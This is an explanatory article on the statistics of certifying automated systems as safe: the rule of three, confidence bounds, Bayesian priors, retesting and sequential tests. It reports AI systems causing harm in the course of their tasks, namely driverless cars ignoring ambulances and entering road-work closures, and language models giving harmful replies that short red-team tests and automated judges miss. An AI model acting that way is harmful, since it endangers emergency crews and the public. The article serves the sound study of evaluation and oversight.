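# How Much Observed Agreement Should Be Required Before Certifying a Situation as Safe

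## What does it mean to certify a situation as safe?

Certifying a situation as safe means deciding that an automated system may act there without a human checking what it does. The decision usually rests on many past observations, in most of which the system did what a competent person would have accepted. How long and clean that record must be depends partly on statistics and partly on how much harm an error could do, because errors that remain undetected after long observation tend to be rare, but some rare errors are very harmful.

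*Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* (MIT News, 2019) describes a case that shows most of the difficulty. A driverless car has neither the training nor the sensors to tell an ambulance with flashing red lights from any other large white vehicle. It repeatedly cruises alongside such vehicles without slowing down, and the human monitor in the driver's seat has no reason to object. When one of the vehicles is an ambulance on a call, the car should pull over but drives on, and the monitor marks the action as unacceptable. All these occasions look identical to the car. If it behaves acceptably in nine out of ten of them, a majority vote, in which the more common label wins, marks them all as safe.

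The example was still hypothetical when Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) based the research behind it on two simple video games in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*. Real cases have since occurred, and in July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. NHTSA (2026) had documented vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones.

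### The terms

A situation is a class of circumstances that the system, or its certifier, treats as the same. For example, the car treats "large white vehicle in the next lane" as one situation, but a human driver would distinguish at least two.

The reference is whatever is used to judge the system's action. Here it is the monitor, but in other settings it may be a label in a data set, an automated judge, or a recorded outcome such as a crash. An agreement is an observation in which the action was acceptable according to the reference, so a crash-free mile and a harmless chatbot reply both count.

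The choice of reference changes the count. A human can correct the car while it drives, or can drive while the software records where its own plan would have differed. The second method takes less effort from the human, but its results are harder to interpret, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out, because two different actions can both be acceptable. If the human brakes where the car would have changed lanes, the software records a mismatch, though there may have been no error.

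The failure rate is the true probability of an unacceptable outcome in the situation, per use or per unit of exposure. Nobody sees it directly. For the car, it depends on how often a large white vehicle is an ambulance on a call, which the car cannot perceive. That might be one time in ten outside a hospital and one in many thousands on a country road, though the car behaves the same way in both places.

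The acceptance threshold is the highest failure rate at which the certifier may certify the system.

Exposure is the amount of use, in trials, miles or hours, that the evidence or the deployment covers. California's 2026 rules for driverless vehicles set a minimum exposure for the evidence. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, light vehicles must log 50,000 test miles, and heavy trucks 500,000, before a company can move to the next permit phase. A mileage requirement alone does not determine how many failures within those miles would be too many.

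### What a certificate permits

Certifying a situation as safe means the system stops asking a human for help in it, and so loses whatever protection that human provided. Without certification, the system can still operate by asking. In the scheme MIT News described, a car that recognises a probable blind spot asks a human which action is acceptable and then continues. Commercial driverless cars already have something similar, with remote staff who guide vehicles through difficult or uncertain moments. After investigating these operations, US Senator Edward Markey (2026) told NHTSA that standards and qualifications for the staff vary widely between companies.

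A safety certification covers only a stated situation, use and period. Regulators of driverless cars call the situation the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the robotaxi company's approved domain in California, which includes every type of road, every speed limit, all hours of the day and all rain and fog within a mapped area. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has accumulated widely on the road. The stated use is ride-hailing and goods delivery.

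In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a deployment permit if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death, according to the state utilities commission's summary of the law (CPUC, 2026). This threshold leaves the regulator room for judgement, but it provides no number to compare with an observed rate of failures per mile.

The period can end abruptly. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another apparently tried to get past a police traffic break. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions, and that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has an effective fix.

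Waymo's approved domain listed freeways as a road type, but the trouble arose on freeways where construction crews were working, so one named situation covered at least two kinds of driving. Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). A reference that counts only crashes would have scored all three cars as agreements. The DMV counted them as failures because a car among road workers is a hazard whether or not it hits anyone.

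### Three rates behind one percentage

A figure such as "90% agreement" tends to run together three rates that need separate treatment.

The observed rate is the number of disagreements divided by the number of observations. The possible rates are the true failure rates that could plausibly have produced that record. Statisticians often report only the upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate that the observations do not rule out at a stated level of confidence. The tolerable rate is the acceptance threshold. It depends on how much harm a failure does and who bears that harm, so it can't be determined by observing the system.

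Nine agreements in ten observations and 9,000 in 10,000 have the same observed rate, but the shorter record is consistent with a much wider range of true failure rates. In ten trials, a system that truly fails 1% of the time will produce exactly one failure about 9% of the time, and a system that truly fails 30% of the time will do so about 12% of the time. The short record therefore hardly distinguishes a fairly good system from a dreadful one. In 10,000 trials, the first system would fail about 100 times and the second about 3,000 times, so neither would be likely to produce a record with 1,000 failures.

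The longer record gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate, near one in ten, but does not determine whether that rate is acceptable. It may be fine for a program that suggests films, but it is far too high for a car beside an ambulance. Collecting another 10,000 observations would narrow the estimate without lowering the rate.

Even a high percentage of acceptable behavior doesn't show how much harm to expect, because that also depends on how much the system is used. If a system truly acts acceptably 99.9% of the time, a thousand uses will produce about one unacceptable outcome, and a million uses will produce about 1,000. Anyone setting a tolerable rate of unacceptable outcomes therefore has to know how much use the certificate will cover.

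A perfect test score can conceal a low rate of harmful responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a language model that gives a harmful response to one prompt in 1,000. If the trials are independent, the model has a 59.4% chance of giving no harmful responses on AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. The observed agreement would then be 100%, even though the model would produce about 1,000 harmful responses in a million comparable uses.

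An agreement percentage also pools easy cases with hard ones. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compared two automated judges on 400 replies that a language model gave to harmful requests. The judges agreed on 361 replies, or 90.25%. But one judge, Llama Guard, marked only 62 replies unsafe, so a judge that marked all 400 safe would still have agreed with it on 84.5% of them. The second judge marked 26 of the 62 safe, which means it missed 42% of the unsafe replies when Llama Guard is the reference.

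### Two ways to be wrong

A certifier can err by certifying a system whose failure rate is above the acceptance threshold (false certification) or by refusing to certify one whose failure rate is below it (false rejection).

Statistics courses call these two errors Type I and Type II, but which error gets which name depends on the default hypothesis. In a lesson from East Carolina University, the default is that a new drug is safe, and the drug counts as unsafe if more than 10% of treated animals develop tumours. Calling a safe drug unsafe is then the Type I error, and calling an unsafe drug safe is the Type II error. If the default were that the drug is unsafe, the names would swap.

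The two mistakes are seldom equally harmful. If a certifier wrongly refuses the car, the company keeps paying monitors, and passengers wait longer for the service. If the certifier wrongly approves it, an ambulance loses time with a patient inside, and NHTSA reminds developers that "every second matters" in such work. The harm also recurs, because the car will treat the next ambulance the same way.

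The two mistakes also come to light in different ways. After a false rejection, the monitor usually keeps watching and adding to the record, so later evidence can overturn the refusal. A false certification ends the monitoring, so people will most likely discover the mistake when someone is harmed.

Still, false certification is not always the worse mistake. In its letter, NHTSA also credits automated vehicles with an "immense potential" to reduce human error. If a car really is safer than the people it would replace, each month of needless refusal also has victims, though nobody can name them. The loss ratio expresses how a certifier weighs the two mistakes. It is the loss from a false certification divided by the loss from a false rejection. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who treats releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

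The idea that more serious errors call for stronger evidence is much older than driverless cars. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) compared two claims: that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Rudner argued that we would demand far more confidence in the first only because being wrong about it would be much worse. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so whoever accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is enough depends on the consequences of a mistake. This also applies to customary confidence levels, and Rudner cites an admission in a statistics textbook of the time that there was "nothing sacred" about them.

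Another philosopher, Jeffrey (1956), replied that scientists do not accept or reject hypotheses at all. On his view, a scientist can report how probable a claim is and leave the decision to whoever must act on it. Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Whichever of them is right about science, a certifier cannot just report a probability, because they must either issue the permit or withhold it. The work can still be divided partly as Jeffrey proposed. A statistician can work out which failure rates are consistent with the record, and someone with the authority to weigh lives against delay can decide which rate is tolerable.

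### What counts as one trial

Estimating a range of possible failure rates from a record requires counting trials, where a trial is one occasion on which the system could have failed. The probability of failure per trial is the share of trials that would end in failure over a very long run, provided that neither the system nor the conditions changed.

The choice of unit can greatly change the measured failure rate. If the car fails every time it meets an ambulance on a call, and meets one every 5,000 miles, its failure rate is one in 5,000 per mile but 100% per ambulance. Over the 50,000 test miles that California asks of light vehicles, it would fail about ten times, and someone counting by the mile could truthfully report 99.98% agreement. The rate per mile helps predict how many failures a fleet will cause in a year, while the rate per ambulance shows that the car cannot handle ambulances.

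Trials are independent when the result of one does not change the chances in the next, as with coin tosses. Many observations are not independent. If the car passes the same delivery van ten times in an afternoon, on the same street and in the same light, the first result almost determines the other nine, so the ten agreements in the log provide about as much information as one.

Kaur gives a similar example from language model testing. An expert tries to get a harmful answer out of a model with a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial because each prompt depends on what came before. A second trial would mean starting from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. An evaluator who logs the hundred prompts as a hundred trials overstates the evidence a hundredfold.

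## What does an unbroken run of agreement prove?

A system that has not failed in n trials has an observed failure rate of zero, but its true failure rate may still be well above zero, since even a poor system can get through a few trials without failing. A longer run without failures rules out more of the high failure rates, because a system that fails often is unlikely to complete one. The standard calculation assumes that the trials are independent and all have the same failure rate.

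### The rule of three

Let p be the failure rate. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing ten trials without a failure, but less than a 5% chance of passing 29.

The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which the chance of a clean run has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

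Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the exact bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten agreements in ten trials, the bound is 26%. A system that fails a quarter of the time can't be ruled out, because it would produce ten straight agreements about 6% of the time. After 1,000 agreements in 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.3%. A language model that gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the test set in Kaur's example, could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%.

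*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) derives a shortcut called the rule of three. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 1,000 trials, the rule gives 0.300%, and the exact bound is 0.299%.

The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. In general, the constant is −ln(alpha), where alpha is the chance of a lucky clean run that the certifier will tolerate. It is 2.3 for 90% confidence, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%.

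The same reasoning works when there are no separate trials to count, only miles or hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of driving T miles without one is e^(−rT). This equals 0.05 when r is about 3/T. A car that completes California's 50,000 test miles without a failure could therefore have a rate as high as one failure per 16,700 miles.

### The warning of 1983

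*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 paper for doctors by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, made the rule well known. They answered no to the title's question, and had in mind cases such as a surgeon with a perfect record or an airline that has never had a fatality, where people easily conclude from "it has not happened" that "it does not happen".

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example about a contrast agent that radiologists have long used and that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients who received it had the reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old one. If the new agent were only as safe as the old one, there would be about a 78%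 chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. To show with 95% confidence that the new agent is no riskier, doctors would need to see nearly 2,000 patients in a row without a reaction.

Surgeons were still making the mistake a decade later, during the boom in keyhole surgery, when some reported series of operations with no deaths or no complications at all. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds ran from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. Smaller series had higher bounds because they provided less evidence, which does not mean that their surgeons were more dangerous. One of the smaller reports had called the keyhole technique the "method of choice", which Eypasch thought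 premature or even irresponsible on the basis of a single study.

### How many clean trials a certifier needs

Solving the exact formula for n shows that a clean run must be ln(alpha)/ln(1 − p) cases long, rounded up, to bring the upper confidence bound down to the acceptance threshold p.

| Acceptance threshold | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
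| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

A threshold ten times as strict needs about ten times as many trials, but raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 54% more. AdvBench has 520 prompts, which is enough to certify a model at a threshold of 1% at either confidence level. A threshold of 0.1% would require almost six times as many prompts, even at 95% confidence.

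People often confuse the two choices in the table, the confidence level and the threshold, perhaps because both are percentages. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) keeps them separate in a procedure for testing control software whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. The buyer runs the software many times in simulation, calculates the upper confidence bound on its failure rate, and accepts it for deployment only if the bound is no higher than the threshold. The confidence level accounts for the uncertainty of a limited test, and the threshold is the highest failure rate the buyer will accept. With 90% confidence and a 5% threshold, 45 runs without a failure would be enough. Raising the confidence level to 99% would increase that to 90 runs, but the software would still be allowed to fail 5% of the time.

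All of these figures are for a run with no failures. Even one failure raises the bound and calls for a different calculation.

### Why there is only an upper limit

A clean record gives a useful upper bound on the failure rate but, unlike most confidence intervals, no useful lower bound, because it is consistent with every rate from the upper bound down to zero. A certifier doesn't need a lower bound, because the concern is that the system might fail too often.

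Statistical software usually calculates two-sided intervals, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When there are no failures, the lower end is zero and can't be wrong, but many programs still allow only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the "95%" interval its software reports in this case really has 97.5% confidence. The constant in the bound rises from 3 to about 3.7, so 1,000 clean trials give a bound of 0.37% instead of 0.30%. Two analysts can therefore report different "95%" limits from the same clean record without either making an arithmetic mistake.

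### What 95% confidence means

The bound after 1,000 clean trials comes from assuming a failure rate and calculating how probable a clean run would be at that rate. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this system fails less than 0.3% of the time, because that would require calculating how probable different failure rates are given the clean run.

The 95% describes the method. If many people test many systems and each calculates a bound this way, at least 95% of the bounds will be above their system's true failure rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people commonly misread confidence intervals as statements about the probability of the true value.

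Suppose a certifier sets the threshold at a 1% failure rate and requires 299 clean trials. A thousand systems apply, of which ten never fail and 990 have a failure rate just above 1%. All ten good systems will pass, and so will about 5% of the bad ones, or 49, by luck. Of the 59 certificates issued, 49 (83%) will be false. If half of the thousand applicants never failed instead, 500 good systems and about 25 bad ones would pass, and fewer than 5% of the certificates would be false. The test is equally strict in both cases. How far anyone can trust a certificate therefore depends partly on the mix of systems that apply, which can't be learned from a clean run.

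Hanley, who helped popularise the rule, still thinks teachers explain confidence intervals badly. Hanley (2026), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print*, suggests teaching students to ask which true values might have produced the observed data. This is easy for a clean run. A system that never fails is certain to produce 1,000 clean trials, and a system that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing so. The clean record is therefore about 20 times as likely under the first system as under the second. Anyone who wants stronger evidence can pick a higher ratio and calculate a new limit, without having to imagine a long series of repeated tests.

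### Why the usual margin of error fails

The margin of error used in opinion polls relies on a normal approximation, which treats the observed rate as following a bell curve around the true rate. For an observed failure rate q in n trials, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). If no failures are observed, q is zero and the formula gives a margin of zero, whether there were ten trials or ten million.

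When Bowyer and colleagues calculated such intervals for language models on a 20-question test of tool use, some had zero width and others extended outside the possible range of 0 to 100%.

More trials do not reliably fix the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the interval contains the true failure rate when that rate is 0.5%. The nominal 95% interval does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The extra trial moves the upper limit for a record with exactly one failure from just above 0.5% to just below it, and about 15% of records have exactly one failure. They also showed that, for any fixed number of trials, the chance that the interval contains the true rate falls towards zero as the true rate does. When failures are very rare, nearly every record has no failures, and the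 interval for such a record is the single point zero, which is wrong. GS and colleagues call such approximations "strictly unsafe" for critical guarantees and use the exact method instead.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Calculating the probability that this particular system is safe requires Bayesian statistics. This requires a prior, which is a judgement made before the test about how probable each possible failure rate is. The test results then shift probability towards the failure rates that made those results more likely.

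Laplace proposed the oldest such answer after Thomas Bayes's own in the eighteenth century. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) trace its history in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*. Laplace started from a uniform prior, in which every rate of agreement between 0 and 1 is equally probable. After n agreements in n trials, the weight on each possible rate is proportional to that rate raised to the power n. The mean of the resulting distribution is the probability that the next trial will also be an agreement, and it equals (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten straight agreements, the chance of a disagreement on the next trial is 1/12, and after 1,000 it is 1/1,002.

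A certificate covers many uses, though, and for many uses Laplace's approach gives a much less reassuring answer. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 clean trials, the chance that the next 1,001 are all clean is exactly one half, and the chance that the next million are all clean is 0.1%.

The mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, accepted this result but regarded such probabilities as minimums for someone who knows only the record. Other knowledge could raise them. The statistician Harold Jeffreys (not the philosopher Jeffrey, who argued with Rudner) objected that Laplace's rule "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". The rule's uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that there are no exceptions, so no amount of evidence can make that possibility probable.

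In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed assigning a prior probability of one half to a failure rate of exactly zero and spreading the other half evenly over all other rates. After n trials without a failure, the probability of failure on the next one is 1/(n + 2)². After 1,000 such trials, the probability that the next million are also free of failures is 99.9%, compared with 0.1% under Laplace's uniform prior.

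The two calculations use the same record and differ only in the prior. Haldane's prior is reasonable for something like Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, the example Wagenmakers and colleagues use. That conjecture may well have no exceptions. It is much harder to justify even odds, before any testing, that a car in traffic will never fail. So a clean run of 1,000 can't by itself support a promise of a million clean uses, and anyone who makes that promise is relying mostly on something other than the run.

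### Priors that are supposed to be neutral

Statisticians have tried to avoid this dependence with "noninformative" priors, which are supposed to have little influence on the answer. With a uniform prior, the 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. A Bayesian can say that the failure rate is probably below that limit, so misreading the confidence bound as that same claim does little harm if the uniform prior is believable.

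Other supposedly neutral priors give different results. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1, and its 95% limit is about 1.9/n. After ten clean trials this comes to 17%, compared with 24% for the uniform prior. Priors even more concentrated at the two ends can push the limit arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and colleagues conclude that nobody can call such an analysis objective when reasonable schools of thought disagree this much. They add that all of these symmetrical priors start with a 50% probability that the failure rate is above one half, which no doctor would believe of a new contrast agent.

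For general use, statisticians often prefer intervals close to the Jeffreys interval. Brown and colleagues recommend either it or Wilson's similar interval for samples of up to 40. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a uniform prior, because the exact interval is wider on average than it needs to be. A certifier is concerned with how often a system just above the threshold would pass, and so has reason to be stricter. After 1,000 clean trials, the Jeffreys limit is 0.19%. If the certifier uses that limit, a system with a true failure rate slightly above it has about a 15% chance of passing. If the certifier uses the exact bound instead, a system slightly above that bound has a 5% chance.

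### When the rule is too loose or too tight

For short runs, 3/n is higher than the exact bound. In a pair of letters about the analysis by Winkler and colleagues (Browne and Eddings, 2002, *Letters to the Editor*), Browne calculated that the excess is at least 20% for fewer than nine trials and 7.8% for twenty. He suggested 3/(n + 1.7), which is accurate to about 1% from three trials upwards. The overestimate from 3/n is on the safe side, and anyone with a computer can avoid it. Browne's letter contains a worse error, giving the exact formula with 0.95 where 0.05 belongs, which would make the bound 58 times too low for 1,000 clean trials.

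The bound can also be far too high for someone who has relevant knowledge beyond the record. In the contrast agent example, Winkler and colleagues assumed before seeing the data that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. After 167 clean cases, their 95% upper limit on the risk was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule of three's limit. Most of that reduction comes from assuming the two agents are alike, so the lower limit is only as reliable as the grounds for that assumption.

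Adding several bounds together also exaggerates the risk, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out in criticizing the rule. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each step has passed 1,000 independent trials without a failure. The bound for each step is 0.3%, so adding the ten bounds gives a failure rate of up to 3% for the whole task. But ten clean records are much less likely to occur by luck than one. If the ten failure rates added up to 0.3%, the chance that all ten records would be clean would be only 5%. The correct bound for the whole task is therefore 0.3%, a tenth of the sum.

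A high upper bound on a test's error rate is not always the cautious choice. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders that gave a positive result for co-author Smith's newborn daughter, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Taking that worst case as the true rate gives the baby a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Their own best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%. Assuming the worst about the test therefore made the illness seem less likely. Similarly, an operator who assumes the worst about how often a safety alarm is false could take too little notice when it goes off.

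In other cases the rule gives too low a figure. This happens when the trials are not independent, as with the car that passes the same van ten times, and when people use the rule to predict a number of failures. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) criticises the common inference that after n clean trials there will be at most three failures in the next n. The rule bounds the average number of failures, and the actual number varies around that average. If the failure rate were 3/n, there would be more than three failures in the next n trials about 35% of the time. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate with a uniform prior, the chance of at most three failures is just under 94%, so the paper proposes a "Rule of Four" for predicting failures. A fleet operator whose cars have handled 10,000 junctions without a failure should therefore be ready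 for as many as four in the next 10,000.

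## What if a disagreement turns up or testing is repeated?

The rule of three applies only when the system has had no failures, but its reasoning also works when there have been some. The certifier calculates the chance of a run with no more failures than the system actually had, rather than the chance of a run with none.

### The bound when there are failures

If a system's failure rate is p, its chance of failing at most k times in n independent trials is

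Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. The 95% bound is the value of p that makes the sum equal 0.05. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bound as the largest error rate consistent with the errors observed. With no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − p)^n, the formula for a clean run. Otherwise, there is usually no simple formula for p, but a spreadsheet can find it as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which is how GS and colleagues calculate it.

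One failure in ten trials gives a bound of 39%. A system that fails 39% of the time has a 5% chance of failing at most once in ten trials (0.7% for no failures and 4.3% for exactly one). With no failures in ten trials, the bound would have been 26%. With 1,000 failures in 10,000 trials, the same observed rate as one in ten, the bound is 10.5%.

A certifier can therefore accept a system that has failed in testing, provided the test is long enough. At a threshold of 1% and 95% confidence, a test needs 299 trials if it allows no failures and 473 if it allows one. To pass the longer test, a system must have an observed failure rate of at most 0.21%, about a fifth of the threshold.

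### How often a good system passes

The operating characteristic of a test is the chance that a system passes it, as a function of the system's true failure rate. For a test that allows no failures, it is the chance that no failures occur during the test. The table shows it for five tests, all with a 1% threshold and 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
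|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 5% | 46% | 99% |
| 4 | 913 | 5% | 52% | 99.8% |

All five tests protect equally well against certifying a system right at the 1% threshold, but they differ widely in how often they reject good systems. A system with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, still fails the 299-trial test about a quarter of the time. Allowing one failure reduces that to 8% but requires 58% more trials. Systems at half the threshold do badly in every row because their results are too hard to distinguish from those of a system at 1%.

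To choose a test length that limits both mistakes, the certifier needs a second failure rate below the threshold, low enough that rejecting a system with that rate would be a waste. The certifier then decides how often to tolerate false certification at the threshold and false rejection at the lower rate, and finds the shortest test that meets both limits. If systems that fail 0.1% of the time should pass at least 90% of the time, the test needs 473 trials, with one failure allowed. If systems that fail 0.5% of the time should pass at least 80% of the time, it needs about 1,940 trials, with up to 12 failures allowed. The acceptable chance of each mistake depends on how much harm each would do.

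### Testing until the system passes

The 5% chance of certifying a system at exactly 1% applies to a single attempt. If the developer can try again after each failed test, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 40%. With unlimited attempts, any system that sometimes works will eventually pass.

Extending a test after a bad result has a similar effect. Suppose a developer plans 299 clean trials, sees one failure, and continues to 473, the number the table gives for one failure. The chance of falsely certifying a system with a 1% failure rate is then 7.6% instead of 5%. If the developer keeps moving down the table as failures appear, that chance reaches 11.8% by the last row. Each row is correct only if the developer chose it before testing. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn about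 this practice, called optional stopping, in road tests of driver-assistance systems, where the extra driving gives a substandard car another opportunity to pass by chance.

Retesting is legitimate if the certifier allows for it in advance. To offer two attempts, the certifier can split the allowed 5% chance of false certification equally between them and run each test at 97.5% confidence, which takes 368 clean trials per attempt instead of 299. Ten attempts would take 528 clean trials each. The developer may stop at the first pass, and the overall chance of false certification at the threshold is still at most 5%.

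Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested a small language model with an added component that reads changes in long streams of events. Each stream had about 43,700 events, and a single misreading counted as a failure of the whole stream. Lee wanted 95% confidence that at least 99% of streams would pass. The system met this target by passing all 299 streams in the first test, but missed it on a fresh machine with new streams, where it passed 298 of 299. Lee then ran a third test with 473 streams, enough to allow one failure, and the system passed 472.

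A pass followed by a narrow miss is unsurprising even if nothing changed between the tests, because a system that fails on 0.2% of streams passes the 299-trial test only 55% of the time. Lee reported all three samples separately. This matters because the third test took place only after the second had missed the target, and a reader who saw just the two passes could not account for that.

### What a repair does to the earlier evidence

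Developers usually repair a known fault before they continue testing, and then someone has to decide how much of the earlier test record still counts.

In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) faced this problem with software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation in which the reactor must shut down. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. If the software failed, the developer would have to fix the fault. One proposal was to then treat the repaired version as completely new and repeat the test. This seemed cautious because it gave no credit for earlier successes.

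But the proposal also leaves out the failure. A failure on the very first demand is a sign of poor quality, and a repair may have removed only one of many faults. Littlewood and Wright therefore suggest keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming that the repair did not change the failure rate. With their uniform prior, the required total is 4,602 demands with no failures (one fewer than the exact bound), 6,635 with one failure, 8,402 with two and 10,041 with three. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software would have to complete another 5,635 demands without failing.

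The rule is awkward when the failure comes late, because software that fails on the 4,602nd demand needs only 2,033 more, fewer than if it had started again. Littlewood and Wright prefer to state the requirement as a prediction, such as the chance that the next 1,000 demands will all succeed. By Laplace's rule, that chance is 82% after 4,602 clean demands. A failure affects this prediction much more than it affects the bound, because the chance after one failure is roughly the square of the chance after a clean run of the same total length. Returning to 82% takes 9,681 demands in all, so even after a failure on the last demand of the original test, the software must complete another 5,079, more than the original test required.

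Assuming that a repair does nothing is cautious but reasonable, because individual software faults can differ by several orders of magnitude in how much they add to the failure rate, and nobody knows in advance how much a particular repair has helped. The assumption can also be too generous, because a repair can introduce a worse fault, which Littlewood and Wright acknowledge their model leaves out. A certifier who uses the rule based on the bound could reasonably also require a full clean test of the repaired version, no matter when the failure occurred, since the prediction rule already requires at least that.

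Another weakness of the original rules is that much of their apparent efficiency comes from the uniform prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recalculated the totals for an assessor who will say only how probable it is that the failure rate lies in each of three ranges. Within each range, they used the distribution that makes the software look worst. In one version, the 82% prediction requires 51,882 demands instead of 4,602 if there have been no failures, and 56,634 instead of 9,681 if there has been one. For some assessors with weaker prior beliefs, no amount of clean testing after a failure would be enough.

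### Looking at the results early

Because testing is expensive, people want to check the results as they come in, but the usual confidence bounds do not allow for this. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, point out that even Wilson's interval, a standard recommendation for small samples, is valid only when the sample size is fixed beforehand. An anytime-valid bound still holds if the certifier checks after every trial and stops whenever they like.

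The oldest method of this kind is the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test, which compares two possible failure rates. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a good system would fail 0.1% of the time. The certifier keeps a score, starting at 1, of how many times more likely the results so far are at a failure rate of 0.1% than at 1%. A clean trial multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. The certifier issues the certificate when the score reaches 20.

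A system with no failures can be certified after 332 trials, one with a single failure after 587, and one with two failures after 842. The corresponding tests with a fixed number of trials need 299, 473 and 628. The extra trials let testers check the results at any time and continue after a failure without having planned for it.

This works because the score behaves like the money held by a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair, because gains from clean trials balance losses from failures on average. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding £20. If the true rate is above 1%, the gambler's odds are worse. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely*, a 2026 paper on recognising AI-generated video, gives the general form of this result, known as Ville's inequality,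 and explains that stopping when the evidence first reaches 1/alpha keeps the chance of a false positive at or below alpha, however often anyone checks.

A system that fails 0.1% of the time is certain to pass eventually, after about 445 trials on average. A system that fails 0.5% of the time has only about a 50% chance of ever passing, because failures tend to lower its score faster than clean trials raise it. Comparing the threshold with 0.5% instead of 0.1% would suit that system better, but it would then need 595 trials to pass even if it never failed.

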